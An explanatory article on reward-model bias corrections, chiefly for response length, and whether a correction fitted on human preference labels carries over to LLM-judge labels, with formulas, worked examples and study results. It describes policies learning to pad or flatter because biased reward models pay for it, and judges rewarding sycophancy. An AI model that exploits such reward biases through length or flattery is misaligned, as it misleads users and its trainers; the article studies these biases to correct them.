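# Transfer of reward-model bias corrections between human and LLM judges

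## What is being corrected, and what would it mean for a correction to transfer?

Reward-model bias corrections make an automatic score for chatbot responses depend less on some superficial trait, such as length. The scores come from a *reward model*, which developers train on many thousands of preference judgments. In each one, a judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train the chatbot to score well. These judgments favour long, neatly formatted or flattering responses more than their quality warrants, and the reward model learns the same bias. Most corrections estimate the size of the bias from data and remove it. The judgments used to come from people, but many now come from language models, and a correction estimated on one kind of judgment may not hold for the other.

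### From one comparison to a trained policy

Suppose a *judge* compares two responses to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" Response A explains in 60 words that the starch recrystallises. Response B takes 180 words, giving the same explanation and adding advice on storage. The judge may be a human rater or an *LLM judge*, which is a large language model (LLM) that a developer has prompted to do the rating. If the judge picks B, the dataset gains a record of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but usually not the reason for the choice.

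Developers rely on comparisons because many requests have no right answer to check against. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's online course gives the examples of judging which poem is better and which tone is kinder.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. In the notation of Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, slightly simplified, the probability that the judge prefers B to A is

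$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\big(r(B) - r(A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. If the reward model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts the model so that the recorded choices become probable. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice: 0.31 here if the judge picked B, and 1.31 if the judge picked A. Only the gap counts. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict exactly the same thing, so comparisons never fix the absolute level of the scores for a prompt.

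The last step applies the scores to the *policy*, the language model that developers want to improve. The simplest method is *Best-of-N*, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Under that penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If B scores one point higher than A and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 7.4.

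So if part of that one point is a reward for the 120 extra words, the policy learns to produce extra words. A slight bias in the judgments can then become a strong bias in the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence and reports that Eisenstein and colleagues found that training greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data.

### Who supplies the judgments

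At first only people could supply usable comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how quickly that changed as models improved, since synthetic data is far cheaper and easier to iterate on. Lambert's *Lecture 7* puts the threshold for usable synthetic comparisons at GPT-4-class models; OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. The Manning edition of the textbook adds the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. The difference matters because noise averages out as a dataset grows, but bias does not.

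Agreement rates give developers a further reason to accept LLM labels. *TaP* (2025), which describes a framework for generating preference data, compared LLM labels with human ones on 300 prompts. Agreement was near or above 80%, with a high of 90.33%, and LLM judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. But a high agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements consistently favor one kind of response. Suppose a human and an LLM judge disagree on 15 pairs in 100, and the LLM judge picks the longer response in 12 of those 15. The LLM judge then chooses the longer response nine more times per hundred than the human does, even though they agree 85% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) makes the same objection to choosing an LLM judge by its accuracy against human preferences, since that figure can hide the peculiarities of the individual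 model. One of the four models it compared lacked the length bias of the other three, so LLM judges can also differ from one another in their biases.

Large preference datasets now often mix human and LLM labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs, from which they selected 26 million to train a family of reward models. In the first stage, which gathered about a million pairs, human annotators labelled some pairs and LLMs labelled others, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. The second stage supplied most of the data and involved no human annotation. A reward model from the first stage and a group of LLMs checked the existing labels, and a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, helped filter them.

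The human part was small, but in a test of a single round, selection by human annotators raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points over the starting reward model, while plain selection by LLMs raised it by 0.1. The human labels were not purely human, because annotators could consult search engines and LLM assistants, provided they made the final decision themselves. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines and tools improved it by 3.2.

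Researchers still release fully human preference datasets, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has over 40,000 samples, but this is roughly one six-hundredth the size of the Skywork training set. Developers who want scale will therefore often use a reward model trained on a mix of human and LLM judgments, and a length correction fitted to that model doesn't reflect any single judge's preferences.

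### What counts as a bias, and why length is the hard case

A judge has a *bias* toward a feature if the judge's preference for it goes beyond what the feature contributes to quality. Huang and colleagues write the same idea as a sum. The score of a response $x$ is an underlying, unbiased score plus a term that depends only on the feature $c(x)$, for instance the number of characters:

$$r(x) = r^{*}(x) + b\big(c(x)\big).$$

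In the bread example, B leads A by 1.0. If the extra length accounts for 0.6 of that, B is still the better response, but the corrected gap is 0.4 and the predicted probability falls from 0.73 to 0.60. If the extra length accounts for 1.2, the corrected gap is −0.2 and A is the better response. A single record that B beat A is consistent with both cases. Distinguishing them requires many pairs and an assumption about how quality varies with length.

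Researchers measure bias on an *audit set*, a collection of prompts and responses set aside for this. One method is to regress the scores on the feature and take the resulting weight, called the *reliance coefficient*. The two stories above correspond to coefficients of 0.5 and 1.0 points per 100 words. Another method, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) applies to LLM judges, takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is preferred and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. If those accuracies are 85% and 65%, the judge has a length bias of 20 points. This method needs reference labels, and it will understate the bias if the labels come from people who also like long answers.

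Length is the standard case partly because it is easy to count, and it is also widespread. Lamparth and colleagues trace the link between reward scores and length from the earliest uses of the method on language models to current ones. According to Huang and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from existing reward models. The LLM evaluators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) departed furthest from human preferences on length and vagueness.

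Longer answers are sometimes better, because more informative answers usually need more words. The storage advice in response B is padding for a student with a chemistry question, but it is the most useful part for someone with bread to store. A correction that treats the whole link between length and score as bias will also remove some real quality, a failure known as *overcorrection*. Lamparth and colleagues cite Bu and colleagues, who examined two ways of suppressing length. Both methods weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

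The strength of the link between length and reward also varies. In work by Zhao and colleagues, cited in the same survey, an uncorrected model's reward rose with length at first and flattened beyond roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a fixed penalty per word would not match the curve.

A human and an LLM judge may differ in their measured reliance on length because one is more easily impressed by long answers, or because one is better at noticing when the extra words help. The length coefficient alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and only the first calls for a larger correction.

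### Three kinds of transfer

*Transfer* means fitting a correction to one judge's data and applying it to another judge's data, or to a reward model trained on that data. People use the word loosely, for practices that rely on very different assumptions.

The most literal way to transfer a correction is to copy a fitted coefficient. Suppose a regression on human judgments gives a length bias of 0.5 points per 100 words, and a developer subtracts that amount from the scores of an LLM judge whose bias is 1.0. Half of the judge's bias remains. In the bread example, B still leads by 0.4 when it should trail by 0.2. Applying the LLM judge's coefficient to the human-based scores subtracts twice as much as it should, so good long answers score too low.

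Copying coefficients can also fail because two judges' scores are on different scales. Coefficients are in units of score, and a more consistent judge produces wider score gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a judge prefers B 73% of the time, the implied gap is 1.0, and if a judge prefers B 90% of the time, it is 2.2. Two judges could therefore weigh length against quality in the same proportion and still have coefficients that differ by a factor of more than two. Rescaling the scores fixes this.

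A developer may instead take a correction fitted on one judge's data and apply it to a reward model trained on the other's. The correction may be a single number, a curve of score against length, or a direction in the model's internal activations. However, the trained model may rely on length more or less than the labels do. Some developers have already balanced their training data for length. Fein and colleagues found that some leading reward models are now biased against long responses, enough to penalize correct but wordy solutions to mathematics problems, and Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to such balancing. Applying a length penalty fitted on another judge's data would make these models worse.

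The least demanding option is to reuse only the procedure and refit it each time. This can work where copying a coefficient and applying a finished correction both fail, because refitting recovers the 0.5 in one dataset and the 1.0 in the other. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of regression on ordinary reward models and on GPT-4 as a pairwise judge, and report that it helped in both cases. Their result supports reusing the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the curve fitted to GPT-4's judgments would work for a reward model trained on human judgments.

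Refitting takes little compute once the scores exist. Their method processes 300,000 scored responses in about 30 seconds on one processor. Correction becomes expensive when fitting or checking it requires new human judgments. A developer will then be tempted to fit the correction on LLM labels and assume that it carries over to human judges.

### The warning against swapping

Lamparth and colleagues advise developers against that assumption, warning that a length correction fitted on LLM-judge data and one fitted on human data "can inherit different sycophancy couplings". Developers should therefore not treat the two as interchangeable, even if each reduces the measured reliance on length to zero on its own audit set. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A *coupling* is a statistical link between two features, so that correcting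 one also changes the other.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose that raters like flattery and that flattering responses tend to be long in the human-labelled data. A regression on length alone then attributes some of the effect of flattery to length, so subtracting the fitted term also removes part of the reward for flattery. If flattering responses tend to be short in the LLM-labelled data, penalising length there raises their reward relative to other responses. Both corrections would pass an audit for length bias, but the first discourages flattery and the second encourages it.

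The warning thus applies to copied coefficients and also to corrections that a developer has properly refitted and that have achieved their stated aim. Two corrections are *interchangeable* if swapping them would change neither the quality of the resulting policy nor its other biases by more than a stated margin. A length audit can't establish this because it doesn't measure policy quality or other biases.

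Lamparth and colleagues cite only theoretical support for the warning. They construct a mathematical example in which moving only the average of the audit data turns a correction that improves the policy into one that harms it. The example shows that the choice of audit data can matter this much. It contains no human or LLM labels, so it can't show whether real human and LLM judgments differ in a way that would make the choice matter.

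## How do the corrections work, and where does the judge enter?

A developer can fit a length correction to the scores a reward model gives or to the choices a judge makes. The two calculations look similar, but replacing the judge affects them differently. Of the other corrections, some involve no fitting, some alter the reward model's internal activations, and others retrain the model.

### Fixed length penalties

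For the simplest correction, the developer picks a number $\alpha$ and subtracts it from the score once for every unit of length:

$$r'(x) = r(x) - \alpha\,|x|,$$

where $|x|$ is the length of response $x$. As a baseline, Huang and colleagues used 0.001 points per character, a value they took from Dong and colleagues. That is roughly 0.4 points per 100 tokens of English. In a training experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, ten to twenty times as much. Both choices can be reasonable, because some reward models spread their scores far more widely than others. For the same reason, a penalty that suits one model may do nothing for another. Huang and colleagues ranked chatbots with eight reward models and found that the 0.001 penalty usually helped, but it had no effect on one model and made another worse.

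An early version adapts to the spread of the scores. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used

$$r'(x) = r(x) + \left(1 - \frac{|x|}{N}\right)s,$$

where $N$ is a length that the policy should not exceed and $s$ is a running average of the standard deviation of recent scores. Each token then costs $s/N$ points. With $s = 1$ and $N = 200$, that is 0.5 points per 100 tokens. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, object that the spread alone doesn't tell a developer how much to subtract. To cancel the correlation between score and length, one also needs their covariance, which keeps shifting during training as the policy writes different responses. They went back to a constant that the developer tunes.

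The size of the constant matters a great deal. Take four hypothetical responses to one prompt:

| Length (tokens) | Original score | Minus 0.5 per 100 tokens | Minus 0.1 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 600 | 2.3 | −0.7 | 1.7 |

Before correction, the responses rank from longest to shortest. A coefficient of 0.5 puts the 200-token response first, followed by the 100-, 400- and 600-token ones. A coefficient of 0.1 only swaps the original top two, so the 400-token response ranks first. Best-of-N would therefore return a different response in each case.

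Two responses swap ranks when the coefficient exceeds their score gap divided by their length gap. The 600-token response scores 0.1 points higher than the 400-token one and is 200 tokens longer, so any coefficient above 0.05 points per 100 tokens reverses their order. The 200-token response scores 0.8 points higher than the shortest one and is 100 tokens longer, and it stays ahead under both corrections. The larger coefficient reverses five of the six possible pairs, and the smaller one reverses one.

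The judge affects this arithmetic only indirectly. Its labels trained the reward model, so its preferences are already in the scores. A judge's preferences can also enter through the choice of $\alpha$. If a developer tries several values and keeps the one whose policy GPT-4 rates highest, the penalty will partly reflect GPT-4's preference for length. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate policies, but compared policies of similar average length to limit this problem.

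### Regression on the reward model's scores

A developer can also estimate the coefficient. Lamparth and colleagues give a general form that handles several features at once. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be measured features of a response, such as its length, its number of headings and a rating of how flattering it is. Least squares splits the score into

$$r(x) = \sum_{j} g_j\,\phi_j(x) + r_\perp(x), \qquad g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r].$$

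Here $\Phi$ is the column of features, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the audit set, $g_j$ is the reliance coefficient for feature $j$, and $r_\perp$ is the part of the score that no weighted sum of the features explains. To correct for feature $i$, the developer subtracts its term:

$$r'(x) = r(x) - g_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

If the developer then repeats the regression on the same audit set, the coefficient for feature $i$ is exactly zero and the other coefficients are unchanged. The algebra guarantees this result, so it provides no evidence about how the correction will behave on other responses.

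The formula for $g$ uses features and scores, but not which response anyone preferred. The coefficient does depend on the choice of responses. A straight line fitted to the four responses above, with an intercept, has a slope of 0.24 points per 100 tokens. If the developer leaves out the 600-token response, the slope rises to 0.37, although the other three scores are unchanged.

The mix of prompts can also affect the length coefficient. Comparisons don't fix the level of the scores for a prompt, so a reward model might score every answer to an essay prompt two points higher than every answer to a trivia question. Essays are longer, so a regression that pools all the prompts would count some of that difference as a reward for length. Lamparth and colleagues give a centred version of the coefficient that such shifts don't affect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*,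 point out that most length corrections target a pooled statistic. These corrections may therefore not carry over to Best-of-N, where each response is compared only with others to the same prompt.

### A curve instead of a coefficient

A single coefficient assumes that every extra token earns the same reward. Huang and colleagues instead estimate a curve $\hat r(\ell)$, the typical score of a response of length $\ell$, and correct the gap between two responses by the gap that their lengths would predict:

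$$\Delta'(x_1, x_2) = \big[r(x_1) - r(x_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(|x_1|) - \hat r(|x_2|)\big].$$

Suppose the typical score is 1.6 at 200 tokens and 2.3 at 600, so length alone predicts a lead of 0.7 points for the longer response. In the table, the 600-token response leads the 200-token one by 0.5 points, so after the correction it trails by 0.2.

The simplest way to estimate the curve is to average the scores of all responses within some distance of a given length, but a narrow window may contain too few responses and a wide one blurs the curve. The main version therefore uses a local regression called LOWESS. For each length, it takes a fixed fraction of the responses, those closest to it in length, and fits a straight line through them, giving nearer responses more weight. The line's value at that length is a point on the curve. LOWESS then gives less weight to responses whose scores lie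 far from the curve and refits, repeating this several times. The method usually fits the curve to the same responses whose scores it then corrects, and a few hundred responses are enough.

The method relies on a strong assumption, which Huang and colleagues state explicitly, that the expected difference in true quality between two responses is zero whatever their lengths. If this holds, the whole curve is bias. But if the longer responses in the data are better on average, the correction removes that advantage as well. A developer who suspects this can multiply the curve by a constant below one before subtracting it, but can't determine the right constant from the scores.

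Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, was 0.29 before correction, 0.21 after the fixed penalty, and 0.02 after local regression. The fixed penalty did worse because it applied the same deduction to every model, whether or not the model gave long responses higher scores. Local regression adapts to each model's scores without using any labels.

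### Regression on verdicts

Two well-known corrections for chatbot leaderboards use the judge's choices as the quantity to be explained.

The first is for AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model the probability that the judge prefers the response of the evaluated model $m$ to that of the baseline $b$ as

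$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \lambda_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms are the overall strengths of the two models. The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation $s$ and applies the tanh function, so widening an already large gap has little further effect. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$ terms measure how strongly each model's results depend on it. After fitting the formula to GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the instructions. This estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

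For example, suppose $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.4$, $\lambda_m = 1$, the model's response is one standard deviation longer, and the instruction term is zero. The predicted probability of a win is 0.59. Removing the length term lowers it to 0.40, so the model is then predicted to lose most comparisons.

The method estimates the length coefficient $\lambda_m$ separately for each evaluated model, so it doesn't produce a single measure of GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward longer responses. It can also attribute losses to length when poor quality caused them. In one test, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They now penalise large length coefficients during fitting, which reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

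The second correction uses human votes. On Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website compare responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group then running the site, adds style features to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}\right).$$

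The $\beta$ terms are the chatbots' strengths, $f_k$ measures a style feature of a response, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters give to that feature. The four features are length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Ranking the chatbots by $\beta$ alone gives a leaderboard with style held constant. In August 2024 this moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Later versions cover more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji counts and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time.

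With all four features in the regression, the coefficient was 0.249 for length and 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer responses that contain them. The length coefficient can likewise absorb the effect of an omitted feature, such as sycophancy, which none of the four features measures. LMSYS also warns that an unmeasured feature, such as a step-by-step explanation of the reasoning, may make a response both longer and better.

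The human length coefficient from Chatbot Arena can't be compared directly with the LLM ones from AlpacaEval, because the two formulas measure length differently. Chatbot Arena divides the difference in length by the sum of the lengths. Before normalisation, responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while responses of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula treats both 20-token differences as equal. Comparing the judges requires fitting the same formula to both sets of verdicts.

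### What happens when only the labels change

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of responses with human labels and asks an LLM judge to label the same pairs. Regressing the judge's verdicts on length will generally give a different coefficient than regressing the humans' verdicts, because the judge will choose the longer response more or less often than the humans did. If the developer instead regresses an existing reward model's scores for the same 2,000 responses on their length, the coefficient will be the same whoever labeled the pairs, because this regression doesn't use the labels.

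The phrase "a correction fitted on LLM-judge data" is therefore ambiguous when the correction is a regression on scores. The developer may have trained a new reward model on the LLM's labels and used that model's scores, in which case the judge enters through training. Or the developer may have used an existing reward model to score the responses in a dataset that an LLM had labelled. Any difference from a human-labelled dataset then comes from the prompts and responses it contains. The judge could still have influenced which responses were included, for instance if the developer kept only the pairs on which the judge was confident.

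Lamparth and colleagues refer to human and LLM audit distributions and write that reliance estimates depend on who labels. By their formula, however, changing the labeller changes the estimate only if it also changes the reward model or which responses are selected. Their warning against swapping corrections applies in those cases, but not when a developer only relabels an audit set for a fixed reward model.

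The two kinds of correction differ in the quantity they explain, though both can use the same statistical technique. When Huang and colleagues applied local regression to GPT-4's verdicts, they first converted GPT-4's probability $p$ that one response is better into a score gap, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They then estimated how this gap varies with the difference in length and subtracted the prediction. The fitted curve describes GPT-4's preferences, so a different judge would produce a different curve from the same responses.

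### Removing length from the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal calculation, but not the formula for the score. Before scoring a response, the model condenses the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. Some direction in the space of hidden states may correspond to verbosity, and the method finds that direction and removes it.

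To find it, Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produce correct solutions. The same model then rewrote these to be more verbose, which increased the average length from 171 to 477 words. The direction is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, scaled to length one:

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{normalise}\big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{verbose}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{concise}}\big).$$

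The correction subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along this direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

Most reward models compute the score from the hidden state with a single linear layer, $r = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + c$. Substituting $\mathbf{h}'$ gives

$$r' = r - (\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h}).$$

So the projection also subtracts a coefficient times a feature. The feature, $\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h}$, measures how verbose the response looks in the model's representation, and the coefficient, $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p}$, is how much the final layer rewards verbosity. If the feature is 3 for a long response and 1 for a short one, and the coefficient is 0.4, the projection lowers the long response's score by 0.8 points relative to the short one's. If the reward model penalises verbosity, the coefficient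 is negative, so the subtraction restores the points the long response lost.

This method needs no preference labels, since the mathematics problems have known answers. The judge enters through $\mathbf{w}$ and the hidden states, because training on the judge's labels shaped both. A direction is meaningful only in the model it came from, so a developer has to find it again for each reward model, but can reuse the same concise and verbose solutions. The verbose rewrites may differ from the originals in tone as well as length, in which case the projection would remove some of both.

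In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons (individual components of a model's activations) whose activity rises or falls with one of five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. When the model scored a response, they replaced the activity of each of these neurons with its median over 500 benchmark examples, so that it was the same for every response. They changed fewer than 2% of the neurons.

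The intervention can have little effect. On pairs where the shorter response was better, it raised the accuracy of FsfairX, one of Shinoda and colleagues' two reward models, from 77.9% to 78.0%. A fixed length penalty raised it to 85.1% but lowered accuracy on pairs where the longer response was better. Measuring the features and neuron activity requires no labels, but they also used the 500 examples to decide how many neurons to change. Those examples include preferred responses, so if accuracy guided the decision, the preferences behind the benchmark influenced the correction.

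### Retraining the reward model

The remaining methods build the correction into training, where the judge's labels are needed again.

*ODIN* gives the reward model two final layers, or heads, on top of the same hidden state. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Training minimises a sum of three penalties. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, applied to the sum of the two scores, so that together they have to predict the judge's choice $x_w$ over the rejected response $x_l$:

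$$-\log\sigma\big(r_Q(x_w) + r_L(x_w) - r_Q(x_l) - r_L(x_l)\big).$$

The second pushes the length information into one head. With $\rho$ for the correlation across a batch of responses, it is

$$|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell),$$

which is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length $\ell$ and the length score tracks it perfectly. The third, $|\mathbf{W}_Q\mathbf{W}_L^\top|$, keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different parts of the hidden state. Once training is over, the developer discards the length head and uses $r_Q$ alone as the reward.

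Chen and colleagues trained this model on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 for an ordinary reward model to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. On pairs where the human raters had preferred the shorter response, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. The model therefore still scores the longer response higher on more than half of these pairs, even though its scores barely correlate with length overall.

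The judge's labels determine what the quality head learns. Chen and colleagues expect the method to be useful for LLM feedback as well as human feedback, since both are biased. A version trained on LLM labels could also reach zero correlation with length, but its quality head would learn whatever else the LLM judge rewards, which could include flattery.

A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore combine retraining with a fitted curve, in a method called FiMi-RM. They first train an ordinary reward model on human preferences and let it acquire a length bias. Next, a small neural network that receives only the length of a response learns to produce an output $\hat r$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage they train the reward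 model further, to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x_w) - r(x_l)\big) + |\rho(r, \hat r)|.$$

The first term rewards agreement with the human labels, and the second discourages any resemblance to the fitted curve. The bias changes with the reward model, so training alternates between the two networks every eight steps. In some cases the fitted curve flattened for long responses and fell slightly for very long ones.

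Unlike Huang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues can't just subtract their curve, because correlation ignores scale. Their small network learns the shape of the bias but not its size in points. The competition between the two terms determines the size of the correction. If the judge strongly prefers long responses, the first term keeps pulling the reward back toward length, so the judge influences both the bias and the correction.

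Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, change the training data instead. They start with two responses, A and B, where the reward model prefers A. They automatically rewrite each response into several versions meant to change its length but keep its meaning, and use a classifier to discard those whose meaning has changed. The reward model then compares each remaining version with the other original response. If more than half of these comparisons reverse its preference, Kim and colleagues conclude that length caused the original choice.

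For such a pair, they add a training example in which B beats a version of A that is about as long as B. They also add examples in which A beats a version of itself that has the same length but worse content. Retraining on these examples is meant to teach the model to ignore length and attend to content.

The original labels, which may come from humans or automated judges, train the first reward model and so influence which pairs fail the test. The new labels come from the rule rather than from a judge, so the corrected model depends less on the original judge and more on the rewriting. If shortening A removed a useful detail and the classifier missed the loss, the reversal was justified, and the new example teaches the reward model to undervalue A.

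## Do humans and LLM judges have the same biases?

Human and LLM judges can both favour a response for reasons other than quality, but LLM judges on average give more credit than humans for markdown formatting and for extra words that add no facts. A correction fitted to one kind of judge may therefore not suit the other. Biases also vary widely within each group. Some LLM judges prefer the shorter of two responses, and human preferences change from one dataset to the next.

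The most useful studies have humans and LLMs judge the same responses, because otherwise a difference in measured bias could come from differences in the responses. Few such studies exist, and most are small.

### What has changed since the first studies

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that LLM judges favoured verbose responses, responses in a particular position and their own output. Even so, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as humans agreed with one another, as Rao and Callison-Burch recount in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Saito and colleagues also described the verbosity bias in 2023. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found systematic biases in both humans and LLM judges, according to Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026).

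LLM judges have since become harder to mislead. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges, including reward models, for 12 biases. The test pairs came from HelpSteer3-Preference, where humans had chosen the better response. For traits such as length or cited authority, a language model added the trait to the rejected response and weakened it in the preferred one. The table shows, for four LLM judges, the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

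| Judge | Length | Cited authority | Attractive formatting | Numbers and technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2 | 20.9 | 42.2 | 15.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 1.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023, while o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from 2025. An invented citation rarely misled the two newer models, but length and formatting still misled them fairly often.

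These percentages overstate the bias of the stronger judges, because rewriting can change a verdict in either direction. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. The counts for GPT-3.5-Turbo were 1,087 and 118. A filtering step may also have made the percentages understate bias. For most biases, Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human preference. This removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which response was better, but it may also remove the pairs most likely to mislead a strong LLM. Nobody asked humans to judge the rewritten pairs, so the test can't show whether invented citations mislead people more or less often than they mislead LLM judges.

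LLM judges still show strong position bias in some tests but little in others. In experiments from 2025, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of identical responses and let them declare a tie. The shares of verdicts for the first and second responses differed by at most 4 percentage points. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made judges choose between A and B, and several strongly preferred one position. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 implies that the model would pick the first of two equally good responses about 80% of the time.

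### Humans, reward models and LLM judges on the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya, Joshi and Yatskar, compares humans with models on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. To get pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer to strengthen the feature, for instance by making it longer without changing anything else. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to weaken the feature again. The judges compared only the two rewrites, because rewriting can alter a text in unintended ways and this exposed both versions to that risk.

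For each feature, three people compared each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict counted. Paid online raters made most of the comparisons, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions were about research on language processing. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) evaluated the same pairs.

The reward models scored the longer version higher on 60.1% of the length pairs, while the human majority preferred it on 33.7%. The figures for jargon were 47.5% and 20.9%. But humans favoured the more structured version about as often as the reward models, which did so 89.5% of the time. The three LLM judges also favoured length and vagueness more than humans did.

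The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is therefore not a gap between LLM and human judges. The reward models were trained on a Skywork collection of preference pairs whose labels the researchers treat as human. In a sample of 2,500 of those pairs, the choices had about the same correlation with length as the new raters' choices, so a simple imbalance in the training labels doesn't explain why the reward models favoured longer responses.

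The researchers also measured how the difference in a feature between two responses correlated with which one was chosen. Averaged over the five features, humans slightly avoided them (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). Neither average would be a good basis for correcting a single feature, because humans liked structure and disliked jargon.

A reward model could choose jargon as often as humans do and still choose it in the wrong pairs. The reward models chose the jargon-filled response in 47.5% of pairs, and the human majority chose it in 20.9%. If their choices had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs, but they disagreed on more than half. The reward models were therefore no better than chance at predicting which jargon-filled responses people would accept. Subtracting a fixed amount for jargon would make a model choose it less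 often, but would not improve its predictions of which ones people accept.

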